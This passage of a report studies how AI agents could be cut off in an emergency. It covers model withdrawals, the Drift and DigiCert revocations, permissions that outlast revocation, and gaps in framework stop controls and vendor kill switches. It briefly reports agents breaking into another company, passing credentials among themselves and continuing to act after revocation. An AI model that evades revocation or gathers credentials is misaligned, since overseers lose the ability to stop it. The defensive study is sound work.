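The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without naming a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the program, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but neither company has published the details.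 OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch suggested, according to Clubic, that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular programming tool while trying to raise revenue before its stock market listing. If that is right, developers may be slowest to cut off their largest customers.

If OpenAI had completed its cutoff of Cursor, programmers could still have entered their own OpenAI API keys and used the models there at standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). They would have lost some convenience, because several of Cursor's features depend on model access that passes through Cursor (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). Removing a business customer therefore doesn't remove that customer's users. To block them, OpenAI would also have had to refuse their personal keys, after working out which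 of its many API customers were using Cursor.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted security partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model.

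The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, has since advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. A developer ordered to cut off only agents would have the same problem if it could not tell agent requests from conversations when the order arrived, and would have to refuse both or neither.

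Anthropic received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its status page reported the suspension at 00:50 UTC, just under three and a half hours later. The suspension covered the chat website, the API, Claude Code and the office agent Claude Cowork, according to tokenmixai's *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* (2026). Amazon's cloud business resells Claude models from its own servers, so Anthropic had to ask it to revoke access there too. IsDown's copy of Amazon's notice is timestamped 36 minutes after Anthropic's. Notion, whose workplace software has Claude built in, disabled Fable 5 at 03:04 UTC, nearly six hours after the directive, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

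These are the times when companies posted notices, and requests may have stopped earlier. They still show that several companies, acting one after another, can take a model off the market in an evening.

But the agents kept working. Notion moved customers' agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, did the same for every agent and workflow that used Fable 5, and reported "zero downtime" in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. Cosmic was advertising its own reliability, but the claim is plausible because switching to another model when one fails is ordinary engineering. tokenmixai, who works for a company that sells access to many developers' models, advised programmers to automate the switch and keep a model from a second developer in reserve. If more companies follow this advice, withdrawing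 a single model will do even less to stop their agents. Model developers sometimes switch customers themselves. Google planned to retire its Gemini 2.5 models in December 2026 and send requests for them to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), whereas OpenAI's retired models return an error.

Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. It found that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its tests suggest that the recall removed little dangerous capability, since the substitutes customers moved to could do what had worried the government.

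On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

### Five withdrawals compared

| What the developer withdrew | Warning to users | What users kept | Outcome |
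|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's web browsing, 2023 | None | ChatGPT without the web; plugins | Back after about 12 weeks |
| ChatGPT plugins, 2024 | Three more weeks for existing conversations | GPTs, which could also call outside services | Permanent |
| Subscription cover for outside agents on Claude, 2026 | Less than a day | Chat; the same agents at a higher price | Covered again through a separate credit, announced in May |
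| OpenAI models in Cursor, 2026 | 76 days | Would have kept access through personal API keys | Never took effect |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | None | Older Claude models, for chat and agents | Fable 5 back after about 18 days |

How much warning users got depended on why the developer was acting. OpenAI normally gives six months' notice before retiring a widely available model, as it did for GPT-5 and o3 in June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Anthropic's three and a half hours show that developers could technically act much faster and give the longer notice for their customers' benefit.

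Removing one feature for everyone disrupts chat least, but it closes only one of an agent's routes to the outside. Cutting off one customer makes sense when that customer is the problem, but it leaves every other company's agents running. Withdrawing a whole model ends conversations with it while agents move elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of the proposal's aim. A developer could close more routes by removing every tool from every model it offers, but none of these cases tested that.

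### Tools on the developer's servers and on the customer's machine

Whether a developer can remove a tool depends on which computer carries out the tool call. OpenAI's servers fetched the pages that ChatGPT browsed, so OpenAI could end browsing for everyone by no longer fetching them. Plugins relied on calls from OpenAI's servers to the plugin makers' servers, which OpenAI could also stop. A developer can likewise stop code that runs in its own cloud and connections that its servers make to a user's email or calendar.

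Other tools run on the customer's computers, where the AI developer can't switch them off. For example, a travel agency might let a model call a program the agency wrote to search its own booking database. The developer can refuse all of the agency's requests, or only those that include a list of tools, which would still let the agency's staff ask the model plain questions. The second option would be imperfect, because the agency's software could also act on the model's ordinary text replies.

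Coding agents such as Claude Code combine the two arrangements. The harness edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, but it has to request each next step from a model on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic refuses a request, the agent stops once its current command finishes. This works only while the harness depends on Anthropic. OpenClaw's users, for example, can switch to another company's model. When OpenAI closed plugins in 2024, an open-source chat program with its own plugin feature was unaffected because it had never been connected to ChatGPT.

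### No known emergency removal for safety

There is no known documented case of an AI developer, on its own initiative and at short notice, switching off a public product's agent features because the agents were dangerous. It may have happened, particularly if a developer removed a minor feature without giving a reason.

OpenAI's withdrawal of browsing in 2023 resembled an emergency cutoff, but its purpose was to protect publishers. The Fable 5 suspension was a security measure, but the government ordered it out of fear that people would misuse the model, and it covered conversations as well as agents. The motive for OpenAI's pause on tool use in September 2026 fit an emergency cutoff, but the pause exempted ChatGPT and therefore the agents the public was using. OpenAI could presumably have turned off the ChatGPT tools that run on its own servers, as it did with browsing in 2023. By 2026,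 though, customers were giving ChatGPT whole tasks to finish, and a sudden removal could have left some of them with a room booked but no flight.

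## Two mass revocations of credentials: Salesloft Drift in 2025 and DigiCert in 2024

OpenAI only had to change its own service to switch off browsing in 2023. Revoking agents' credentials would require action by the many other companies that issue them. Two incidents with other causes give the best idea of what that would involve.

In August 2025 thieves used stolen tokens to get into hundreds of companies' customer records through Drift, an AI chat agent, and the companies that had issued the tokens cancelled them. In July 2024 DigiCert, which issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, had 24 hours to revoke about 83,000 certificates and took nearly five days.

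### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce through OAuth, a standard for giving one application access to an account in another. After an administrator approved the connection, Salesforce issued access and refresh tokens, which Drift stored. Drift also held tokens for other services, such as email, so Salesloft's systems contained credentials for getting into the systems of hundreds of other companies.

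Between March and June 2025 an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder downloaded material from the company's code repositories and explored the systems behind Salesloft and Drift, then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens. Salesloft published these findings in early September without explaining how the intruder got into the GitHub account, as Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* noted.

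The thieves were using the tokens by 8 August. They exported large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers. They then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon cloud accounts and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. The researchers think finding these credentials was the main purpose of the theft.

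Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. SQ Magazine counted at least 22 that had confirmed by September that they were affected, including the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. The number that lost data is probably between the two.

The victims had little chance of noticing the theft themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, points out that everything the thieves did passed through an app the companies had already approved. Salesforce's servers received valid Drift tokens and answered the requests.

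### The revocation of 20 August and what it missed

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's connection to Salesforce. This was 12 days after the first known misuse and two days after the last misuse Google had recorded. Google's report gives only the date, so the revocation may have taken minutes or most of a day.

Salesforce could cancel all the tokens at once because it had issued them all to the same named application. It did not need to work out which companies the thieves had stolen from, and the unaffected companies lost their connection too. OpenAI made a similar choice when it shut down its research containers in July 2026.

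Salesforce also removed Drift from AppExchange, its store for add-on software, during the investigation. This made it harder to reconnect Drift. Otherwise, an administrator who found that Drift had stopped working might have approved the connection again, and Drift would have stored the new tokens in systems the thieves had already entered.

The revocation left Drift's connections to other services in place. When Google first published its report, on 26 August, Salesloft's position was that the theft did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google announced that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of email accounts on Google Workspace, Google's office software. Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. This was 19 days after the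 thieves used the email tokens and eight days after Salesforce revoked its own tokens.

Salesforce could not revoke the email tokens because Google had issued them. A complete revocation would have required a list of every service that any customer had connected to Drift, and then action by each of those services. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as stolen. Each company had to open Drift's settings page, look up its own connections and revoke them one at a time.

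The revocation also did not affect the credentials that the thieves had found in the stolen data. If a customer had once sent a support team a database password and the team had saved the message in Salesforce, the thieves could keep using that password after Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens. Larsen and colleagues therefore urged companies to search their records for exposed passwords and keys and replace any they found. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends giving AI agents only the permissions they need, reviewing those permissions regularly and monitoring the agents from the first day. Narrower permissions would not have made the revocation faster, but they would have reduced what the thieves could copy before it.

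Drift itself was still running on 26 August, since Google was sending customers to its settings page. For a while, Drift was close to the state that the proposal to cut off agents would produce, because the chatbot was available but had lost one of its main tools. Cutting the one connection known to be unsafe stopped being enough when Google found a second. By early September Salesloft had taken Drift offline as a security precaution, and Salesforce had restored its connection to Salesloft's other products.

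### The 24-hour rule for website certificates

When a browser opens a hotel's website, the site sends a certificate, a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the site's operator controls that web address. Other programs, including agents calling a hotel platform, rely on the same kind of certificate. If the authority revokes a certificate, browsers and other programs may refuse to connect to the site or warn the user against it.

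Certificate authorities follow rules that they and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum. One rule, which DigiCert (2024) quotes in its notice to customers, requires an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its check on who controls the web address "should not be relied upon". For other faults, the authority has five days. The limit is shorter for a faulty check because it could have let an impostor obtain a certificate for somebody else's website.

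Each browser maker enforces the rules through its list of trusted authorities, and an authority removed from the list has little left to sell. About a month before DigiCert's incident, Google announced that Chrome would drop the authority Entrust, citing a pattern of compliance failures. Many of these were failures to revoke certificates on time, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). DigiCert therefore had a recent example of what could happen if it revoked certificates late.

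DigiCert's fault was a missing underscore in one of its checks that customers control a web address. Customers can pass this check by creating a record under the address that contains random text supplied by DigiCert. In one version of the method the text must begin with an underscore, but since 2019 part of DigiCert's software had neither added the underscore nor checked for it. DigiCert told customers that the chance of the random text matching a real address was "practically negligible". A commenter on the incident report disagreed, because some companies let the public create addresses under their domain and rely on the underscore to stop those users from obtaining certificates for the domain. An attacker could have exploited the fault deliberately. The 24-hour limit for revocation applied regardless of how large the risk was.

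### Twenty hours to make the list

Jeremy Rowley, who ran DigiCert's compliance team, wrote in *DigiCert*, an incident report on the public bug tracker of the browser maker Mozilla, that a researcher had asked the company about the underscores on 3 July. Support staff thought the question was about a display change and kept asking the researcher for the serial number of an affected certificate. The company did not find the fault until it reviewed its code on 27 July.

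DigiCert filed its first public report at 02:17 UTC on 29 July and promised to begin revoking as soon as it knew which certificates were involved. It finished the list and emailed customers at 22:36, just over 20 hours later. The list had 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

Revoking the certificates would have taken DigiCert about an hour and a half, but finding them and writing to their owners took more than ten times as long. In the discussion under Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, a second report about the delay, the company explained that the staff who could search its database had not been readily available and had relied on compliance experts to define what to search for. The records did not reliably show which customers had included an underscore on their own, so DigiCert listed every valid certificate that the faulty system had approved by that method. Some of these were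 probably sound.

DigiCert started the 24-hour clock when it had the list. Commenters objected that a certificate authority could then gain time by finishing the list slowly. If the clock had started with the public report, customers would have had less than four hours left when the email arrived.

Replacing a certificate is simple for a small website whose software does it automatically. Most of the affected customers did not have such software, and a large organisation may have to install new certificates by hand on many machines. Some customers thought the email was a scam, and others said they never received it. Resellers failed to pass the notice on. DigiCert added a banner to its customer website, but some customers did not log in during the next five days.

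DigiCert has since set a target of producing such a list within six hours at any time of day or night. It trained two more teams to search the database and began testing them without warning. The first test met the target.

### The court order and the extension

On 30 July the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that the revocation might temporarily disrupt websites, services and applications. DigiCert reported that customers in telecommunications, cloud computing, healthcare and critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, relayed similar concerns.

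DigiCert consulted the browser makers. Chrome's representatives replied that they could not grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the harm of revoking on time against the harm of waiting. They added that they would not punish a certificate authority solely for one late revocation. DigiCert had to decide, knowing that a delay would break the rules but probably would not lead Chrome to stop trusting its certificates.

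One DigiCert customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs websites through which employees of US companies manage their benefits, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. It sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a US court can impose without first hearing the other side. Alegeus argued that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, that it would face penalties and lawsuits, and that the problem was entirely DigiCert's mistake. It also argued that a seven-day delay would do little harm, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025).

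The court granted the order about 20 hours after DigiCert sent its notice and, by DigiCert's account, roughly an hour after Alegeus asked for it. DigiCert's terms of use allowed it to revoke a certificate without notice when industry rules required it, but the judge ruled without hearing DigiCert's side.

The order protected the certificates for 72 Alegeus websites, less than 0.1% of the certificates on DigiCert's list, for up to seven days. Yet 51 minutes after the order, DigiCert decided to delay the other revocations too, for up to 120 hours from the original notice. It attributed this wider delay to the risk to critical services.

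At first DigiCert planned to extend the deadline only for customers who could show exceptional circumstances, and gave them until the next day to send in their reasons. About 500 requests arrived, and reviewing them took so much staff time that on 1 August DigiCert instead extended the deadline for everyone who had not finished. It revoked all the website certificates at about 19:30 UTC on 3 August and told customers to allow up to four hours for the change to spread. By DigiCert's own count, this was almost four days late. It revoked a further 1,308 email certificates on 9 August.

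Nobody knows how much damage an on-time revocation would have done. Chrome's representatives accepted that customers faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure. DigiCert later doubted most of the individual claims, since customers had written them in a hurry and had a strong interest in the outcome. The most common complaint was a lack of time, and DigiCert thought the requests were unlikely to include exceptional cases. A few hospitals or telephone networks may still have been in danger, but DigiCert had no way to identify them among hundreds of others in a single day.

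DigiCert and Alegeus settled their dispute without a hearing. DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and on 2 August the two companies asked the court to withdraw the order. The court did so the next day.

The case alarmed others in the industry, who feared that customers would routinely go to court to avoid revocation. The CA/Browser Forum presentation in Tokyo in March 2025 listed possible responses, such as requiring certificate authorities to contest court orders blocking revocation and publishing the names of customers who obtain them. DigiCert's lawyers advised that a contract could not stop a customer from going to court.

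One commenter under Rowley's report thought DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but also no time for a hospital to install a new certificate. DigiCert instead chose to tell customers that it would grant no more exceptions, and to promote software that can replace a certificate automatically when the authority is about to revoke it.

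### Comparing the two revocations

| | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | DigiCert, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | OAuth tokens issued by Salesforce, Google and other services | 83,267 website certificates, all issued by DigiCert |
| Organisations | More than 700 potentially affected | 6,807 customers |
| Time taken | 12 days from first known misuse to Salesforce's revocation; 19 days for Google's | Nearly 5 days from the notice to customers; the rule allowed 24 hours |
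| Main cause of delay | The companies did not know about the theft, and then did not know how far it went | Compiling the list, then customers' requests for more time |
| What remained afterwards | Other services' tokens; credentials copied from the stolen data | Replacement certificates, as intended |

An issuer can cancel a huge number of credentials quickly if it knows which ones to cancel. Salesforce knew because the tokens were labelled as Drift's, and a hotel platform could likewise find every token it had issued to ChatGPT. That search would miss anonymous MCP clients and agents using saved passwords. DigiCert's records were incomplete, so it revoked every certificate that might be affected. A platform that revoked all its unlabelled tokens would also cut off ordinary software, such as a company's payroll program.

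The issuer also needs to be able to withstand objections. The Drift revocation protected Drift's customers, who were the victims of the theft. DigiCert's customers had to replace their certificates while most of the benefit went to visitors to their websites, and many asked for a delay. An emergency involving agents could easily put users in the same position as DigiCert's customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the harm fell on another company. If a similar fault appeared in a public model, a bank using it for customer service would lose a service that had worked well, because of damage done to somebody else.

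That bank would probably ask for an exception, and so would many others once they heard one was available. An issuer that wants to spare certain agents, such as those that support a hospital, would do better to agree on the list in advance. Acting faster would also leave less time to seek a court order. Alegeus had 20 hours to find a judge, whereas Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in less than four. A court could still order an issuer to restore access afterwards, but by then the most dangerous period might be over.

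The analogy is weaker for what happens after the revocation. DigiCert wanted its customers to have new certificates and helped them get replacements as fast as possible. An order to cut off agents would fail if an agent, or its owner, could request a new token a minute later. Drift is the better model here, since Salesforce took the app out of its store and Google disabled the connection as well as cancelling the tokens.

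DigiCert also had advantages that nobody would have in an emergency involving agents. It had issued every certificate on its list. A written rule specified when it had to revoke certificates and how quickly, the public could follow its progress, and browser makers could put it out of business if it ignored the rule. It still took almost five times as long as the rule allowed. Far more companies issue credentials to agents, and they share no comparable deadline.

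Most legitimate holders in these cases were not trying to keep the credentials that the issuers cancelled. Salesloft helped revoke Drift's tokens, and DigiCert's customers would have accepted any working certificates. Alegeus fought the revocation openly, in court, but wanted only a few more days to replace its certificates.

An agent that lost its access might look for another way in. The closest comparison is the Drift thieves, who used the stolen tokens to gather other credentials that would work without them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents passed credentials to one another with no thief directing them. If an agent had gathered credentials from a customer's accounts, its owner would have to do more than cancel its tokens. The owner would also have to find out what the agent had read and replace every password and key it might have copied, as Google told Drift's customers to do.

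## What keeps running after an agent's access is revoked

Replacing every password an agent might have copied may not stop it, because agents are also granted permissions legitimately, and some of these keep working after an administrator revokes them.

### Permissions that outlast the order

In the simplest case, an unexpired access token keeps working at a service that does not check with the issuer. A service that does check may rely on a stored answer, known as a cached authorisation, which is why OpenAI's Control Room can take 35 seconds to stop a research job.

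Administrators often revoke credentials by class, for example every OAuth token belonging to one application. If an employee has pasted a personal API key into the agent's settings, the agent's requests appear to come from that employee, and revoking the application's tokens leaves the key working.

Agents also set up work that continues without them. A coding agent can write a script and schedule it to run every night on the company's server. The script needs no AI model and may have its own key. An agent may also give part of a task, and some of its permissions, to a second agent that works for it, called a sub-agent. The sub-agent may run at another company that never hears about the order to revoke access.

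Payments can also continue after an agent's access is revoked. If the agent signed its user up for a monthly subscription, the merchant requests each charge without using the agent's credentials. A hotel that obtained approval for a card payment at booking can collect the money weeks later. To stop these charges, somebody has to work out which ones the user still wants, then cancel the others with the merchant or ask the bank to block them.

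### Calculating the time to a complete cutoff

Let *L* be a credential's remaining lifetime when someone orders its revocation, and let *D* be its propagation delay. The exposure *E* is how long the credential still works, which is the smaller of the two:

*E* = min(*L*, *D*)

An agent can act until the last of its credentials stops working, so the time to a complete cutoff, *T*, is the largest exposure:

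*T* = max(*E*₁, *E*₂, …, *E*ₙ)

Suppose a travel company's main agent plans trips and has passed permissions to two sub-agents, one that books hotels and one that emails customers. Each of the three has a token that lasts an hour. The main agent has also scheduled a job for 02:00 every night that looks for cheaper rooms and rebooks them, using an API key with no expiry date. At 14:10 an administrator revokes the three agents' tokens.

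| Credential | Remaining lifetime | Propagation delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent's token | 50 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Booking agent's token | 20 minutes | Unlimited: the hotel platform checks only signature and expiry | 20 minutes |
| Email agent's token | 55 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Nightly job's API key | Unlimited | Unlimited: the order does not include it | Unlimited |

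All three agents have stopped by 14:30, but the job still runs at 02:00 and may rebook rooms with nobody watching. If the administrator had included the job's key and the hotel platform had refused it within a minute, *T* would have been 20 minutes. A faster email service would not have reduced that figure, because the booking agent's token would still have lasted longest.

The table includes only credentials that existed at 14:10. Suppose the booking agent also has a refresh token, and the issuer takes five minutes to stop accepting it. At 14:14 the agent could obtain a new one-hour token, which the hotel platform would accept until 15:14. In the worst case, access lasts for the issuer's delay plus a full token lifetime, or 65 minutes here. An administrator should therefore stop new tokens from being issued before looking for old ones.

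With thousands of agents, one forgotten key can make *T* unlimited, so a more useful measure would be the share of credentials that services refuse after a minute, an hour and a day. In the example, that share is three out of four after 20 minutes, and it stays there until someone finds the key.

The formula also covers only new requests. An action that a service has accepted, or that the harness has started, may finish later.

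### Stop controls in agent software

Many developers build agents with a framework, a ready-made kit for writing the harness. Frameworks usually let a person approve an action before it happens, cancel a run or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The main tests used small programs with no AI model, so any failure came from the framework.

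Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action. In all five, a second action in the same step could go ahead while the run waited for a person to decide on the first, so rejecting the plan could come too late to prevent part of it. In some frameworks, actions also took effect after the software reported that the run had been cancelled or had timed out.

Khan then connected real models to unmodified frameworks, and an action went through despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This rate probably overstates the everyday risk. Models produced the kind of plan that triggers the fault at most 14% of the time, depending on the model and task. In more realistic retail tasks, they made changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. But Khan found 13 public reports of related failures with cancelled and resumed runs.

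Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause and rejects them after a cancellation. It blocked every failure Khan had measured, in all six frameworks, and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so an outside trial would be useful.

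So in an emergency, a company could cancel all of its agents' runs and still see some of their actions go through. The services receiving those actions would have to refuse them too. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agents' permissions, likewise named enforcing permissions at the moment an agent acts as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Notices that arrive but change nothing

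Large companies may run many gateways between their agents and their tools, each with its own stored copy of the permissions, so a revocation must reach every gateway. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when one part of this delivery fails.

The researchers set up 16 servers in Amazon's cloud, with eight gateways and two receivers. Each receiver passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 test calls after a revocation. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged the notice and stored it, so the system recorded the revocation as delivered. Its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call changed a file or a database.

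The result was identical in 30 rounds, and again when the researchers rebuilt the whole system. The test shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that anything has stopped. It doesn't measure how often such faults happen, and the proportion, almost half, has no wider meaning because it follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways.

In a smaller trial, a real agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. When every gateway enforced the order, the agent made 31 further calls in 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the fault was present, it made 344 calls, which produced 145 changes. The agent used an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, and completed few of its tasks, but it still readily continued to act.

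Liu and colleagues propose that companies track a revocation through six stages. The issuer records it, a sender queues it, a receiver acknowledges it, the receiver stores it, every gateway enforces it, and no forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards. Their monitoring program reports a revocation as complete only after the last stage, using receipts from each gateway and a separate check of the files and databases. Recording the receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds. The program can't account for a gateway missing from its list.

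The researchers also simulated ways to repair failed deliveries across 1,000 gateways. When 20% of the gateways missed the usual notices, checking a shared log left each gateway wrongly allowing about 50 calls, while a second, independent delivery route cut that to fewer than one. When half the gateways missed the notices, the second route still worked better but exceeded the researchers' preset limit on messages.

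This affects how to measure *D* in the formula. A vendor that stops timing when a receiver acknowledges the notice will report a propagation delay of seconds, even if some gateways never enforce the order.

### Sub-agents and copies

Delegation makes it harder to decide which agents should lose access. Suppose the travel company's email agent takes instructions from both the trip-planning agent and a billing agent, and the company withdraws only the trip planner's right to use it. Disabling the email agent and everything below it would also break billing. But if the booking agent had passed work to an agent at another company, a revocation limited to the travel company's own records would miss that agent.

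*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that when a permission link is withdrawn, an agent should lose its authority only if every chain of permission leading to it runs through that link. If *G* is the whole network of permissions, *e* is the withdrawn link, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents with a chain back to someone entitled to give permission, the agents to cut off are those in reach(*G*) but not in reach(*G* without *e*). Cryptographic signatures on each link let a service check which agents to cut off without contacting a central authority.

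The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had permission from more than one source, and in 8 a shared agent's permissions crossed organisational boundaries. Disabling whole branches would have wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases. VERA's rule avoided this in all 320.

An order to stop every agent would need less of this precision, because it would be meant to cut off the shared agents too. But the paper describes a mistake that would matter a great deal in a mass revocation. Suppose a company withdraws both of the email agent's sources of permission at once. If its software processes each withdrawal separately, the other source will appear intact both times, and the email agent will keep running. The software has to calculate the effect of all the withdrawals together. VERA determines which agents should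 lose access, but not how quickly the services that must refuse them are notified.

Agents that copy or modify themselves are also harder to cut off. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a copy that is offline when its parent loses access and later presents a stored permission. Restoring a backup might also bring back an old version. Zhu and Wang propose a central register of every version, which services would check before each action. Revoking a parent would disable its descendants, including any that came online later, and a restored version would need fresh permission. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, but the register can control only actions that are checked against it.

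Giving each agent its own identity makes it possible to stop one without affecting the rest. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers ran a group of attacking agents against a single gateway and planted a decoy credential. Three agents used it. The gateway revoked each one's access on first use and refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept working. In another trial, a legitimate agent already had the right key but chose the decoy and lost its access. Automatic revocation can be very quick, but a company would need a way to restore agents stopped by mistake.

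### Queues, scheduled jobs and prepared payments

An agent that works for days may leave unfinished work at several services. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can keep its authority in effect after revocation, including queued messages, timers, reservations and operations that a service has prepared but not completed. Zhu and Wang also note that cancellation in MCP and in A2A (a standard for communication between agents) is a request that the other side may be unable to carry out in time.

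Ordinary signs that an agent has been cut off can mislead. In one example, an agent makes a reservation and puts a message in a queue asking another program to complete it. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. All three steps succeed, but the other program later reads the message and completes the reservation.

Zhu and Wang's repair starts with a cut, which stops the issuing of any new permission that depends on the old one. Each service then sets up a "fence", a check that refuses actions relying on the old permission at the moment they would take effect. Finally, the operator accounts for everything in transit between services. Work with separate, valid permission can continue. If a service cannot give evidence of what remains, the result is "indeterminate", and the operator may not treat the agent as stopped.

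Tests of the design covered 17 cases on one computer, with simulated services. Cancellation alone let a late action through in both cases that tried it. A cut alone also let through an action that the agent had already scheduled. With a cut and a fence together, the service refused the late action in both cases. The tests are too small and artificial to show how real services would behave, but they support the view that an action has to be refused where it takes effect.

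If the hotel platform has a record that the main agent created the nightly job's key, it can refuse the key along with the agent's tokens. The platform has no way to connect the key to the agent if an employee created it by hand. A company could solve this in advance by keeping a list of each scheduled job, the key it uses and the agent that set it up.

The merchant or the bank is usually the last party that can refuse a subscription charge, and they may not know that an agent arranged the subscription. Blocking every charge that an agent might have started would also stop people's rent and phone payments. In an emergency, it would be more practical to block new payments by agents, tell users which recurring charges their agents had set up, and let users cancel them.

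### What the vendors' stop products cover

Companies that sell products for stopping AI agents describe limits similar to those in the research. Okta, an identity provider, sells a product for managing agents that includes a "kill switch". As of June 2026, this was a manual procedure, according to Okta's support page, and Okta had planned automatic triggers but not released any. An administrator had to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. These steps prevented the agent from obtaining new tokens, but existing tokens remained valid until they expired unless the administrator also revoked them. Without that revocation, *E* in the formula equals the remaining lifetime of the existing tokens.

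GitHub's emergency control for business customers used to act on all of a user's credentials at once. In August 2026, GitHub began letting administrators revoke one type at a time, such as personal access tokens or the tokens of OAuth applications, according to its *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*. Administrators can now leave trustworthy credentials in place, but they can also miss an agent more easily, because a programmer might have connected a coding agent through any of these types and no type is used only by agents.

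On Buildkite, a service for building and testing software, an administrator can revoke all of an organisation's OAuth access and refresh tokens, including those of remote MCP connections. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, this doesn't affect personal API tokens, browser sessions, the tokens of the machines that run builds, or OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token. A user can also reauthorise the same connection immediately. Salesforce avoided this in the Drift case by removing the app from its store.

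Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers give an outside supplier temporary access to their accounts, and says that revoking it ends the supplier's session immediately. According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, customers can't revoke access this way if it was approved by a root user, the owner login with full control of the account.

The software company ServiceNow argues that the severity of the response should match the problem. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports two examples that ServiceNow vice president Bhakti Pitre gave at an Okta event. An agent that has stopped producing results may only need a pause, while one that is allowed to offer 10% discounts and starts giving 100% needs a full stop. ServiceNow benefits from this view because it sells a product that maps which business processes depend on each agent. Such a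 map would still help someone decide quickly which agents to spare.

Each of these controls, like MuleSoft's switch, works within a single customer's account or organisation. To stop agents across an industry, thousands of administrators would have to use their controls at about the same time, and many of those controls would cover only some of the agents' credentials.

### The NIST guidance on tokens

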